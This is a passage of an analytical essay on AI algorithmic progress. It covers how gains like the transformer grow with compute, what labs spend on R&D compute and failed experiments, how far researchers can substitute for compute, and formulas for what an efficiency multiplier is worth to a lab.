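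Their test models were tiny, but the 22,000x estimate covers a period in which models grew enormously. So they trained LSTMs and transformers at eight widths, up to 11 million parameters for the LSTMs and 29 million for the transformers, on ordinary web text with 40 tokens per parameter. They put the same effort into tuning the learning rate for each type. They also turned off dropout, which LSTM researchers used to reduce overfitting on the small datasets of the time, because it made the LSTM worse when data was plentiful.

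As compute grew, the transformer's loss fell faster than the LSTM's. In the November 2026 version, the exponents are 0.093 for the transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM, a ratio of about 1.4. Every tenfold increase in the transformer's compute therefore multiplies its advantage by about 2.4. In the original November 2025 version, the advantage was 6.3x at about 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26x at about 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. The revision raised these figures to 7.9x and 29x.

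None of the other changes they tested showed this pattern. The curves for a 2017-style transformer and a modern one were nearly parallel, as were those for transformers trained with AdamW and with plain gradient descent. This suggests that refinements to the transformer since 2017 multiply effective compute by a small, roughly constant factor, whatever the size of the training run.

### How far the extrapolation reaches

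Gundlach and colleagues write that the transformer's advantage exceeds 100x at 10²³ FLOP. Extrapolating from the two original measurements to the same compute gives about 14,000x. Between those measurements, compute C grows 30-fold and the multiplier m grows about 4.1-fold, so m grows as C^0.42.

That end point is more than three million times larger than the larger measurement, and today's largest runs are about a thousand times larger still. Over that range, small errors in the measurements greatly change the result. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from Forethought, a research group that studies how advanced AI may develop, puts the second measurement at 28x and about 10¹⁷ FLOP. A line through that point reaches only about 2,800x. The result is just as sensitive to the exponents. If the LSTM's exponent were 0.072 instead of 0.067, the multiplier would grow about a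 quarter as much between 3 × 10¹⁶ and 10²³ FLOP.

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) provides some independent evidence at intermediate sizes, using the translation results in the original transformer paper. The smaller transformer took 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP to train and did at least as well as an earlier system that took 7.7 × 10¹⁹. The larger one took 2.3 × 10¹⁹ and roughly matched a system that took 1.2 × 10²¹. From these ratios, Sanderson and colleagues estimate a gain of 20x to 50x. The line through the two original measurements predicts about 290x at 10¹⁹ FLOP, which is too high if the translation results are a fair guide. The curve that Gundlach and colleagues fitted in their first version gives 91x for 2017, which is closer. So the advantage probably grew with compute, but 14,000x looks like an overestimate.

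The LSTM's settings may also have held it back. Far fewer people have studied how to scale LSTMs than transformers, and Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that better settings could shrink the gap or even change the exponents. As a precedent, they cite plain gradient descent, which researchers long considered inherently inferior for transformers until a 2025 study found that the right settings removed most of the difference.

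### Rebalancing model size and data

The second large scale-dependent gain came from dividing compute differently between model size and training data, without a new architecture. With a fixed amount of compute, a lab can train a larger model on less text or a smaller model on more. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended putting most of any extra compute into the model, with parameters growing as C^0.73 and tokens as C^0.27, where C is compute. The Chinchilla paper of 2022 found that parameters and tokens should grow about equally. For a run of 10²³ FLOP, the older rule gives a model of about 220 billion parameters trained on 75 billion tokens, while the Chinchilla formula gives about 15 billion parameters and 1.1 trillion tokens.

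Gundlach and colleagues work out what the correction is worth by taking the Chinchilla formula as true. They calculate the loss of a model built by the older rule, then the compute that a correctly balanced model would need to match it. The ratio depends on the size of the run in an odd way:

| Compute of the run built by the older rule (FLOP) | Multiplier from rebalancing |
|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ | 2.6x |
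| 10¹⁷ | 1.5x |
| 10¹⁹ | 1.0x |
| 10²⁰ | 1.2x |
| 1.3 × 10²² | 3.7x |
| 10²³ | 7x |

Someone who tested the change between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁹ FLOP would have seen the gain shrink to nothing and concluded that large runs didn't need the change. The 2020 rule was nearly right for the sizes its creators could test. Later work found that the error arose because they used small models, left out the parameters that represent the vocabulary, and kept the warm-up period the same length in every run.

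Byrnes says in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that nobody corrected the mistake until 2022 because it made little difference until training runs became very large, and because finding it required many expensive runs. Labs with a lot of compute therefore lose the most from such an error and are best placed to find it.

### What the two changes add up to

Gundlach and colleagues' revised estimate of the total gain since the LSTM is 3,360x at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, which they take as the size of a frontier run in 2023. The switch to the transformer contributes 352x, rebalancing 3.7x and everything else 2.6x. Because these factors multiply, their shares are compared on a logarithmic scale, where the transformer accounts for about 72% of the gain, rebalancing for 16% and everything else for 12%.

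The total is much less certain than the ranking. The abstract that Gundlach and colleagues published for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, still has 6,930x, about twice the revised figure. Under different assumptions, the revised total ranges from 485x to 35,860x, which includes the earlier estimate of 22,000x. But the share due to scale-dependent changes was close to 90% both before and after the revision.

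Gains that grow with scale change what a yearly rate of progress means. Byrnes imagines that the transformer was N times as efficient as the LSTM at the scale of 2018 and 10N times as efficient at the scale of 2025. If labs had switched in 2018 and then changed nothing except the size of their runs, the usual statistical method would still show a further tenfold improvement by 2025, or nearly 40% a year, without any new inventions. Using figures from the paper's first version, Forethought puts the gain by 2025 at 21,400x at the frontier, where compute grew, but only 155x if every run is held at 10¹⁸ FLOP. Most of that 155x still comes from the single switch to the transformer.

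The measured rate also depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of mixture-of-experts transformers, each trained with more compute than the last. The models' efficiency rises 63% a year relative to the LSTM. It stays constant relative to an ordinary transformer because the paper assumes that mixture-of-experts doubles efficiency at every size. A lab deciding what to pay for a new idea already uses transformers, so the comparison with an ordinary transformer is the relevant one.

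A more basic objection is that methods a decade apart can't be compared directly. Checking a multiplier over the LSTM at 10²³ FLOP would require training an LSTM with at least that much compute, which nobody has reason to do. Developers in 2014 also used small datasets, didn't balance model size against data as developers do now, and aimed at different tests. The multiplier over their methods therefore relies on a hypothetical model, judged by a measure that few people cared about then.

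The same objection applies to multiplying yearly gains over a long period. An improvement may help the models of its time and then stop helping, because larger models don't need it or because it raises scores on tests that no longer matter. Filtering the training text is a possible example. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, a paper cited by Forethought, found that with enough compute it is best not to filter at all. The biggest architectural changes have held up better, since the transformer still beats the LSTM at every larger size anyone has tried. The objection is strongest against totals in the thousands and much weaker against a comparison of two current methods at the same size.

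### Which improvements need large runs?

Sanderson and colleagues, at the University of Chicago, tried to sort well-known improvements by how much their benefit depends on compute. They call an improvement compute-independent if it helps about equally at small and large scale, and compute-dependent if it helps little, or does harm, until the run is large. They estimated the gain from each one using published results, then tested five of them on two small GPT-2-style models, training each for 50,000 steps and comparing how many steps it took to reach the same loss.

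| Improvement | Class | Gain from published results | Model of about 50 million parameters | Model of about 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | dependent | 20x–50x | not tested | not tested |
| Mixture-of-experts | dependent | 7x–11x | not tested | not tested |
| Sparse attention | dependent | 4.8x–7x | 0.52x | 0.96x |
| Multi-query attention | dependent | 1x | 0.67x | 0.93x |
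| Layer normalization | independent | 1.67x | 1.84x | 1.42x |
| Rotary position encoding | independent | 1.7x | 1.87x | 1.35x |
| FlashAttention | independent | 1x | 1.06x | 1.00x |
| Last three combined | independent | none given | 3.48x | 1.80x |

Sparse attention, in which each token attends to only some of the earlier ones, roughly doubled the compute needed by the smaller model and made almost no difference to the larger one. Multi-query attention, the memory-saving design, followed the same pattern. Sanderson and colleagues take this as support for their classification. The results do change with scale in the direction it predicts, but they show a penalty disappearing, and neither design became clearly beneficial. The reported multiplier of 0.96 for sparse attention in the larger model also looks wrong, because that model finished with a lower loss than the baseline (3.418 against 3.542),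 which should give a multiplier of at least 1 by the paper's definition.

The combined gain from the supposedly compute-independent changes fell from 3.48x to 1.80x when the model roughly doubled in size. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, but a gain that nearly halves between them is hardly independent of scale. The 3.5x figure comes from the smaller of two very small models, so it is a poor guide to what these changes are worth to a large lab.

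Estimates of the gain from mixture-of-experts differ widely, even though it is one of the leading examples. The survey's 11x figure comes from comparing the chip-hours used to train DeepSeek-V3 and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which also differ in many other ways. Gundlach and colleagues put the gain at 2x at most. Forethought points to two papers, one that found a gain of 7x at 10²² FLOP and the other 20x at 10²⁰ FLOP. In both papers, the gain grows with compute. If those papers are right, Gundlach and colleagues understate how much progress depends on scale.

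What counts as a large training run also changes over time. Peter Barnett estimates in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) that the work behind the original transformer took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. A single modern chip running at 400 trillion operations per second could do that in a little over a day. The transformer needed large runs to reach its full value, but its inventors needed only what is now a trivial amount of compute to see that it was better.

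### Who gains most

If one lab trains with 10²⁴ FLOP and another with 10²⁶, a constant 2x improvement doubles effective compute for both, and the larger lab stays 100 times ahead. If the multiplier instead grows as C^0.2, effective compute grows as C^1.2, and the larger lab's lead widens to about 250 times. The same improvement then gives the larger lab a larger percentage gain. Gundlach and colleagues expect new architectures to widen the gap between large and small developers for this reason.

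Large labs may also be better at finding such ideas. Josephson, one of the Chicago researchers, attributes perhaps 99% of the cumulative gain to compute-dependent changes and argues that labs need a lot of compute to discover and confirm them. The researcher Tom Davidson disagrees because he thinks smaller experiments provide enough evidence to extrapolate from. He notes that progress hasn't slowed even though frontier-sized runs have become rarer. Josephson replies that a "small" experiment at a leading lab now uses dozens or hundreds of H100 chips, far more than most outsiders have.

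Davidson's argument works well for a change like the transformer. If the exponent ratio is 1.2, the multiplier grows 2.5-fold over a hundredfold range of compute. A lab should be able to detect this growth with a series of modest runs if it looks at the slope of the gain as well as its size. The argument works badly for the Chinchilla correction, where the trend at small sizes pointed the wrong way. Forethought adds that scale-dependent ideas become easier to notice as runs grow, since even a clumsy first version of the transformer would easily beat an LSTM today. A lab with small runs could have the right idea early and fail to recognise it.

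It is unknown how much of this applies to post-training. Forethought expects reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers to depend on scale, because a model has to solve some of the problems before training can reinforce its successes, and small models plateau at a lower level of performance. But nobody has published a curve showing how the gain changes with compute, as Gundlach and colleagues did for pre-training. These methods have driven much of the recent improvement in what models can do, yet labs have no public way to estimate from a small-scale result how large the gain would be at the scale they actually train.

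## What it costs to find a better method

Small tests can mislead, so labs run many experiments at several sizes before they use a change in a large run. The final training run behind a released model uses only a small part of a lab's R&D compute. The rest goes to experiments, synthetic data and models the lab never releases.

### Where the development budget goes

*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai. The OpenAI figures come from an earlier Epoch AI estimate. MiniMax and Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese developers, disclosed their R&D compute spending when they went public in Hong Kong in January 2026.

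| Company | Period | R&D compute | Share spent on final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | about $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

For every dollar that went into final runs, OpenAI spent more than nine on other development work, and even MiniMax spent more than three.

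The two Chinese companies' accounts give the totals but not the cost of final runs. Denain and Wu estimated that cost from the number of operations each released model took:

cost = FLOP / (peak speed × utilization × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

The analysis assumes Nvidia H800 chips with a peak of 989 trillion operations per second, rented at $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. It also assumes that pre-training runs achieve 15–35% of that peak speed, a share known as utilization. At 25% utilization and $2.00 an hour, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 1.1 million chip-hours and costs $2.2 million. The cost falls to $1.2 million with the most favourable values and rises to $5.6 million with the least favourable. To test how much these assumptions affect the shares, the analysis recalculates them 50,000 times with randomly drawn values. It also matches each period's spending to models released a quarter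 later, since labs pay for development months before a release.

MiniMax's share is the least certain. Its video model Hailuo 02 probably cost about $18 million to train, but the 90% interval runs from $5 million to $51 million. Excluding the Hailuo models lowers MiniMax's share to about 12%, which is too low because the total still includes the experiments behind them. If Hailuo 02 cost $51 million, final runs would account for nearly half of the budget. Z.ai's total covers only compute services it bought from others, so including its own machines would lower its share below 12.3%.

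These are shares of spending. Final runs probably account for a larger share of operations than of spending, because chips sit idle more often during research while engineers fix bugs or restart failed jobs.

Spending outside final runs also includes synthetic data, which goes into the released model and so should not be counted as search. Denain and Wu do not separate its cost from that of experiments. Search probably takes most of the money, but the figures show only that final runs do not.

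### Budgets in 2026

Spending has grown several-fold since 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) puts OpenAI's reported cloud bill, which includes the cost of serving customers, at $6.8 billion in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). If half of that goes to R&D, OpenAI's R&D compute will cost five times as much as it did in 2024.

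Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on R&D compute in 2025 and about $2.7 billion on inference, according to Epoch AI's reading of press reports. R&D compute was about 42% of the company's total spending that year.

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October to sell shares to the public, gives newer figures. Compute and infrastructure cost $8.945 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $2.334 billion in the same period of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Most of this went to R&D and less than a third to serving customers, according to Downing's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). Anthropic therefore spent more than $4.4 billion on R&D compute in six months, more than in all of 2025.

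Anthropic's compute spending is still rising fast. Forlini (2026) reports in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* that it was $5.6 billion in the second quarter, and Josh You reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that it was nearly $10 billion in the third. Part of the increase comes from higher prices. Epoch AI wrote in May that the hourly price of a GPU had risen by about 30% during the year, so the same experiment on the same chip had become more expensive.

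By the formula above, a final training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would cost Anthropic roughly $225 million. Company statements suggest that most of its frontier models used at most about that much compute. Anthropic would have needed nine such runs to use up half of its 2025 R&D compute. The estimate could be off by a factor of two or more, partly because Anthropic rents many of its chips from Amazon and Google on terms specific to the company.

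### How much compute single discoveries took

Budgets show what a year's search costs, but not what any one discovery required. The main evidence on individual discoveries is *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, for which Peter Barnett catalogued 36 pre-training innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each innovation, he estimated the total compute used to train every model in the original paper, including comparison runs. He also recorded the speed of the hardware used.

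Most of the totals are tiny by today's standards. The experiments in the FlashAttention paper took about 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, which would cost around $1,400 by Denain and Wu's formula. Nine of the 36 innovations used almost no compute. Most of these are faster ways of doing a calculation that give a mathematically identical result, so researchers can check them without training a whole model. Some still need a lot of hardware. Testing ZeRO, a method for spreading a model's training over many chips, took a negligible number of operations but required the equivalent of about fifty H100s.

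Leaving out the nine, the compute behind an innovation grew 2.53x a year (95% confidence interval 1.86x to 3.38x). Hardware speed grew 2.14x a year, and Barnett's summary that requirements double annually is based on that figure. Computing power per dollar improves by only about 1.3x a year, so spending on each innovation also nearly doubles annually. If the trend continues, the median innovation that needs real training runs will take 10²⁴ FLOP in 2028, or about $2.2 million, which is still very little for a lab that spends billions. Frontier training runs have been growing by 4x to 5x a year, so the experiments in a typical paper are getting smaller relative to the runs they are meant to improve.

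Barnett then asked how many of the innovations researchers could still have developed if a government had capped their compute. The answer was about half, with a cap at GPT-2's training compute or a limit of eight H100s. He concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that US export controls on chips probably won't slow it much in rival countries.

The calculation has errors in both directions. Researchers under a cap would run smaller experiments and stop the bad ones earlier, so more than half of the innovations might still have been developed. But a real cap would also cover unpublished work, such as failed ideas, early trials and later tests at full scale. Barnett counts none of this, and since he relies on open models, he also misses whatever the leading labs keep secret. His totals are good evidence that someone with little compute can have a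 valuable idea, but poor evidence of how much compute a lab needs to develop one that works at scale.

### Why failures belong in the price

Suppose a lab tries 100 ideas in small runs at $200,000 each. Ten look promising, so it tests each of these again in larger runs for $3 million, and two hold up. The small runs cost $20 million in total and the large ones $30 million, or $25 million per success. A paper about one of the successes would mention only the $3.2 million of experiments on that idea. The 98 ideas that failed took 87% of the lab's total spending.

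The lab has to count the cost of the failures because it couldn't have known in advance which two ideas would work. If it treated $3.2 million as the price of a success, it would search for improvements worth $10 million each and lose $30 million. A rival that learns which two ideas worked can test only those, for $6.4 million.

Gains that grow with scale make the search more expensive. If some good ideas look useless in small runs, the lab has to take more candidates to the large tests or accept missing some. Say it promotes 20 ideas instead of 10 and finds three successes instead of two. The total rises from $50 million to $80 million, so the third success costs $30 million, compared with an average of $25 million for the first two.

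All these numbers are invented, and nobody outside a lab can calculate its real average, but the OpenAI figures allow a guess. In 2024 the company spent about $4.5 billion on R&D compute outside its final runs. If its training efficiency rose 3x that year, the gain equaled about six multipliers of 1.2x, at $750 million each. If efficiency rose 10x, the gain equaled twelve or thirteen, at about $360 million each.

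Those averages are too high to the extent that the money paid for synthetic data, or for new abilities that an efficiency figure doesn't capture. They also leave out salaries, which makes them too low, as does counting any gains that OpenAI got free from published research. Still, they are hundreds of times larger than anything in Barnett's catalogue, even at his projected costs for 2028.

### Can researchers replace compute?

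A lab that is short of chips could try to make up for it with more or better researchers, who might choose their experiments more carefully. Economists describe how well one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If the wage of a researcher rises by 1% relative to the price of compute, a lab that minimizes its costs will use about σ% more compute per researcher. A standard formula for progress with labour L and research compute C is

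progress = (0.55 · L^ρ + 0.45 · C^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

At σ = 1 this becomes L^0.55 × C^0.45. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses this version, which he takes from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt. With the same weights, the value of σ makes a large difference to a lab that gets more research labour but no more compute:

| σ | Speed of progress with 10 times the labour | Speed with unlimited labour |
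|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0x | 2.2x |
| 1 | 3.5x | no limit |
| 2 | 4.8x | no limit |

Economists have tried to estimate σ from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their resources between chips and staff, using data from 2014 to 2024. Compute became much cheaper over those years while wages changed little, and the labs responded by using far more compute per employee. That gives a σ of 2.58, which would mean that labs can easily substitute compute for researchers and researchers for compute.

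The result reverses if compute is measured by the number of experiments a lab can run near the size of a frontier run. Frontier runs grew so quickly that each such experiment became more expensive, even as the price of a single operation fell. The estimate of σ is then −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the margin of error easily includes zero. At zero, additional researchers achieve nothing unless the lab also gives them more experiments to run.

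The economists lean towards the near-zero estimate but put limited weight on it. Caution is reasonable because they had research compute for only one company in one year, OpenAI in 2024, and assumed that every lab had the same ratio of research to training compute in every year. That assumption is doubtful, since Denain and Wu's figures suggest that MiniMax's ratio is quite different from OpenAI's. The staff numbers also include people who do no research.

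The two estimates differ on how much a lab can learn from small experiments. Labs could learn a lot from them about the transformer but very little about the balance between model size and data, so the elasticity probably varies with the kind of idea, and a single σ for all AI research may not exist.

Better methods also reduce the compute needed to search for further improvements. A multiplier of 2 halves the compute a lab needs to test an idea on a model of given quality. But labs tend to use such savings to train more capable models. If their experiments have to scale up with those models, an informative experiment will take no less compute than before.

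### AI agents in the search

AI agents now do some of the work that only researchers could do before, but they run on chips that a lab could otherwise use for experiments. At Anthropic, AI-driven research used about 12% of R&D compute during a week in July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). At the average rate of spending in the first half of the year, that is about $90 million a month. The 12% figure is one of the metrics Anthropic proposed in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Campbell's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (2026) reports another, the share of the company's AI R&D work that its model Claude "leads", which is 26%.

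When researchers produce more, progress speeds up by a smaller factor. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers each produced eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026, a figure the company says almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that they produced four times as much as they would without AI. With σ = 1 and constant compute, four times the labour speeds up progress by only 4^0.55, or about 2.1x, and doubling the rate of progress takes 3.5 times the labour. Anthropic put the overall effect of Mythos Preview, the model in question, well short of 2x. So either the staff overestimated their gains or compute limits progress more than the formula implies.

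The most detailed outside check is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, as AP (2026) reported, and attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI itself. Readers can't fully assess this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers catch up. METR also acknowledges that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

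Tadepalli disputes the 80% figure. He argues that if AI makes researchers faster, the lab has a strong incentive to buy more compute to test their additional ideas. When he counts that compute's contribution separately, AI's share falls below half.

The spending figures partly support him. Anthropic's compute bill grew 3.8-fold between the first halves of 2025 and 2026. If R&D compute grew at the same rate, the formula with σ = 1 gives a speed-up of about 1.8x from compute alone, which is most of the doubling. That probably overstates compute's contribution, since new ideas tend to get harder to find and a lab may need more of both inputs just to maintain its old pace. But it is hard to argue that a lab could have kept its compute constant and got most of the acceleration from agents.

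Anthropic is still betting heavily on agents. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the company's core business plan is to have AI build better AI, and it tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if that plan fails.

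## What a multiplier is worth to the lab that holds it

A lab that spends hundreds of millions of dollars searching for a 1.2x multiplier needs to estimate what it is worth. That depends on how much the lab spends on compute, how much of that spending the multiplier affects, and what the lab does with the gain. For OpenAI in 2024, a year's use of a 1.2x multiplier was worth about $80 million by one way of counting and about $1 billion by another.

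### Saving, replacement cost and added profit

Let S be a lab's yearly spending on compute and m the multiplier. A lab that is content with its old performance now needs to spend only S/m, so it saves

S(1 − 1/m)

A lab that keeps spending S gets as much effective compute as mS would have bought with the old method. The extra compute that the improvement replaces would have cost

S(m − 1)

The saving can never exceed the lab's original compute spending, S, however large the multiplier, while the replacement cost has no upper limit. The saving understates the multiplier's value to a lab that has a better use for the gain than repeating its old results, and the replacement cost overstates it for a lab that would never have bought so much extra compute at full price. For example, a 10x multiplier on $500 million of spending replaces $4.5 billion of extra compute, which the lab might not have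 wanted at that price.

A more direct measure is the profit that the improvement adds once the lab has adjusted its spending. For small gains this is about S ln m, where ln is the natural logarithm (derived below). S ln m always lies between the saving and the replacement cost.

The table uses two amounts from Denain and Wu: the roughly $500 million that OpenAI spent on final training runs in 2024, and its roughly $5 billion of R&D compute.

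| Multiplier | Spending S | Saving | S ln m | Replacement cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2x | $500 million | $83 million | $91 million | $100 million |
| 1.2x | $5 billion | $833 million | $912 million | $1 billion |
| 2x | $500 million | $250 million | $347 million | $500 million |
| 2x | $5 billion | $2.5 billion | $3.5 billion | $5 billion |
| 10x | $500 million | $450 million | $1.2 billion | $4.5 billion |
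| 10x | $5 billion | $4.5 billion | $11.5 billion | $45 billion |

For a 1.2x multiplier, the highest result is only 20% above the lowest, but changing S from final runs to R&D compute changes every result tenfold. The choice of formula makes a tenfold difference only for very large multipliers.

### Which spending to count

R&D compute is a better base than final runs alone for valuing an improvement that helps all training. Most improvements help experiments too. For example, an optimizer that speeds up a large training run usually speeds up the smaller runs that lead to it. If a lab has divided its budget well, the last dollar it spends on experiments is also worth about as much as the last dollar it spends on final runs, so a saving in either is about equally useful.

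Few improvements help everything equally. Generating synthetic data is inference, and so is much of reinforcement learning, in which the model has to produce many attempts before it can learn from them. Suppose that pre-training takes 40% of a $5 billion budget, and that a new optimizer has a multiplier of 1.2 there and no effect elsewhere. The lab saves $333 million instead of $833 million, and its multiplier for the budget as a whole is only 1.07. (The 40% is invented.)

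A gain that grows with scale needs separate figures for large and small runs. If a new architecture has a multiplier of 2 in OpenAI's final runs but only 1.1 in everything else, it saves $250 million on the final runs and $409 million on the rest, or $659 million in total. Applying the 2x to the whole budget would give $2.5 billion, nearly four times the correct figure.

Inference spending belongs in the base when the improvement makes a model of given quality cheaper to run, usually by making it smaller. Under the Chinchilla rule, the best number of parameters grows as the square root of compute, so a multiplier of m lets the lab shrink the model by a factor of about √m. For m = 1.2, the model is about 9% smaller and costs roughly 9% less to run. That would save about $235 million of the $2.7 billion that Anthropic spent on inference in 2025, compared with $683 million on its R&D compute.

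The lab gets the inference saving only if it holds quality constant. If it uses the gain to train a better model of the planned size, each answer costs as much to produce as before, and the benefit comes from higher prices or more customers. Adding the inference saving to those extra earnings would count the same gain twice. Some improvements, such as multi-query attention, affect only inference, so their value depends only on the cost of serving customers.

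The savings also depend on whether the base is the cost of renting the chips or of buying them. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, told Patel in 2024 that the $100 million people cite as the cost of GPT-4 was only the rental price, and he estimated that the whole cluster cost around $500 million. A 1.2x gain saves $17 million on the first figure and $83 million on the second. He argued that a company building the biggest cluster has to pay for all of it, because it can't rent one that size for three months. He is right about how much money the company needs. But the chips keep working after the run ends, so the purchase price is the right base only for an improvement that stays useful for the rest of their life.

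Labs also differ greatly in how much they spend on compute. Anthropic spent over ten times as much in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai together, according to Epoch AI. A 1.2x gain replaces $28 million of compute for MiniMax, which spent $141 million on R&D compute, and $1 billion for OpenAI at its 2024 spending. OpenAI could therefore justify spending about 35 times as much as MiniMax to find the same gain.

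### Two published dollar figures

James Betker's *Compute Multipliers* uses the example of a company that has spent $100 million on 4,000 H100s, which he prices at $25,000 or more each. A 5% multiplier could save the company $5 million. This figure is the replacement cost, S(m − 1) with m = 1.05. The saving at equal performance is $4.76 million, so the distinction hardly matters here, but for a 2x multiplier the replacement cost would be $100 million and the saving at equal performance $50 million.

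Betker's observation about large clusters raises his figure slightly. If a cluster with 20% more GPUs runs only 18% faster, the company needs about 5.6% more GPUs to run 5% faster. Those 222 GPUs would cost $5.6 million, still not counting buildings, networking and electricity.

Amodei gave the better-known figure in March 2025, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*. While warning about industrial espionage, he said of algorithmic secrets that "there are $100 million secrets that are a few lines of code". He didn't explain the figure, and he may have meant what such a secret costs to find or what it would be worth to a thief. Still, one can calculate how large an efficiency gain would have to be to be worth $100 million.

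If a multiplier is valued at the cost of the extra compute it replaces, a 1.2x gain is worth $100 million to a lab that spends $500 million on compute, which is about what OpenAI's final training runs cost in 2024. A lab that spends $100 million would need a 2x gain to get the same value, while a lab that spends $5 billion on R&D compute would need only 2%. Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on R&D compute in 2025, so a gain of about 2.4% would have been worth $100 million to it.

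The remark is therefore modest for a frontier lab, provided the gain holds at full scale and applies to most of the lab's training. A multiplier of about 1.2x, which Amodei calls small, would have replaced $820 million of Anthropic's R&D compute in 2025. The formulas also assume that the lab would not otherwise have found the improvement that year. If its researchers would have found it three months later anyway, having it early is worth about a quarter of what the formulas give.

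### Other public estimates

No other public source seems to put a dollar value on a single improvement, though several come close. Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay series Situational Awareness estimates the value of American labs' secrets in compute. He argues that stealing them would be worth as much to China as having a cluster at least 10 times larger, and that the advantage could grow to 100 times. For a lab that spends $1 billion, a 10x multiplier replaces $9 billion of compute but saves only $900 million at equal performance, and S ln m is $2.3 billion. Which figure is closest to the secrets' value depends on how the lab would use them. The estimate also covers many improvements together, about two years' worth at the 3x annual rate of progress Aschenbrenner assumes.

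*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, points out that a stolen training recipe is valuable only to someone with enough compute, data and engineering talent to carry it out, although someone without them could sell it. This is consistent with the formulas, in which an improvement is worth nothing when S is zero. The RAND study does not try to quantify the effect of losing a particular insight. Epoch AI's *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026) says that top researchers know the results of experiments that would be very expensive for rivals to repeat, but it gives no amount.

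METR (2026) estimates that finding each 1% improvement in the NanoGPT speedrun costs about $2,500, which is 16 hours of a person's work at $150 an hour, rounded up. This is the cost of finding a gain, not the gain's value to a lab. The estimate is based mainly on interviews with two leading contributors, who had spent about 140 hours on six records that together improved the time by 9.8%. They recalled spending most of their time on ideas that failed. The estimate omits GPU costs, which were modest, and the earlier research that some of the records drew on.

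A 1% gain is worth $2,500 to anyone who spends $250,000 on compute, and $50 million to a lab that spends $5 billion. A lab can't simply adopt speedrun improvements and get back 20,000 times what they cost, because a speedrun lasts less than two minutes and many of the tricks are specific to it. When METR had AI agents attempt further improvements, the speedrun's maintainer said the changes were mostly tweaks to settings and less useful for other models. METR also notes that a lab may need to spend millions of dollars on training compute to see how well a pre-training method works on a frontier model.

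### How much profit it adds

Labs buy compute because they expect better models to earn more. Let C be the amount of compute a lab buys, p its price, and V(mC) what the lab expects to earn from effective compute of mC. The lab chooses C to make its profit,

V(mC) − pC

as large as possible. It goes on buying until the last unit of compute earns exactly what it costs:

m · V′(mC) = p

Here V′ is the extra earnings from one more unit of effective compute. Now suppose m rises by a small amount Δm. The compute the lab already has becomes more effective by C · Δm, and profit rises by C · V′(mC) · Δm. Since V′(mC) equals p/m and pC equals S,

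added profit = S · Δm/m

Adding up many such small steps gives S ln m, as long as S stays about the same.

The lab will probably also change how much compute it buys, but for a small gain this has little effect on profit, because the compute it adds or gives up earns about what it costs. A small improvement is therefore worth S ln m whether the lab then spends more or less.

For larger gains, S can change a lot, and the exact increase in profit depends on V, but it can be bounded without knowing V. The lab can always reproduce its old result and keep the saving, so its profit rises by at least S(1 − 1/m), where S is what it spent before. Without the improvement, the lab could have reached its new effective compute by spending m times as much, so its profit rises by at most (m − 1) times its new spending.

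We can get a single number by assuming that earnings grow as a power of effective compute, V = k(mC)^a, where k is a constant and a lies between 0 and 1. The lab then maximizes profit by increasing its compute spending S in proportion to m^(a/(1 − a)), and its profit is S(1 − a)/a. With a = 0.5, spending grows in proportion to m and profit equals spending. A lab that spends $5 billion on compute earns $10 billion and keeps $5 billion. If it finds a 2x multiplier, it spends $10 billion, earns $20 billion and keeps $10 billion. The multiplier is therefore worth $5 billion a year, compared with the $3.5 billion given by S ln m.

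The result changes considerably with a:

| Value of a | Spending after a 2x gain | Profit added, if the lab spent $5 billion before |
|---|---|---|
| close to 0 | almost unchanged | $3.5 billion |
| 0.25 | $6.3 billion | $3.9 billion |
| 0.5 | $10 billion | $5 billion |
| 0.75 | $40 billion | $11.7 billion |

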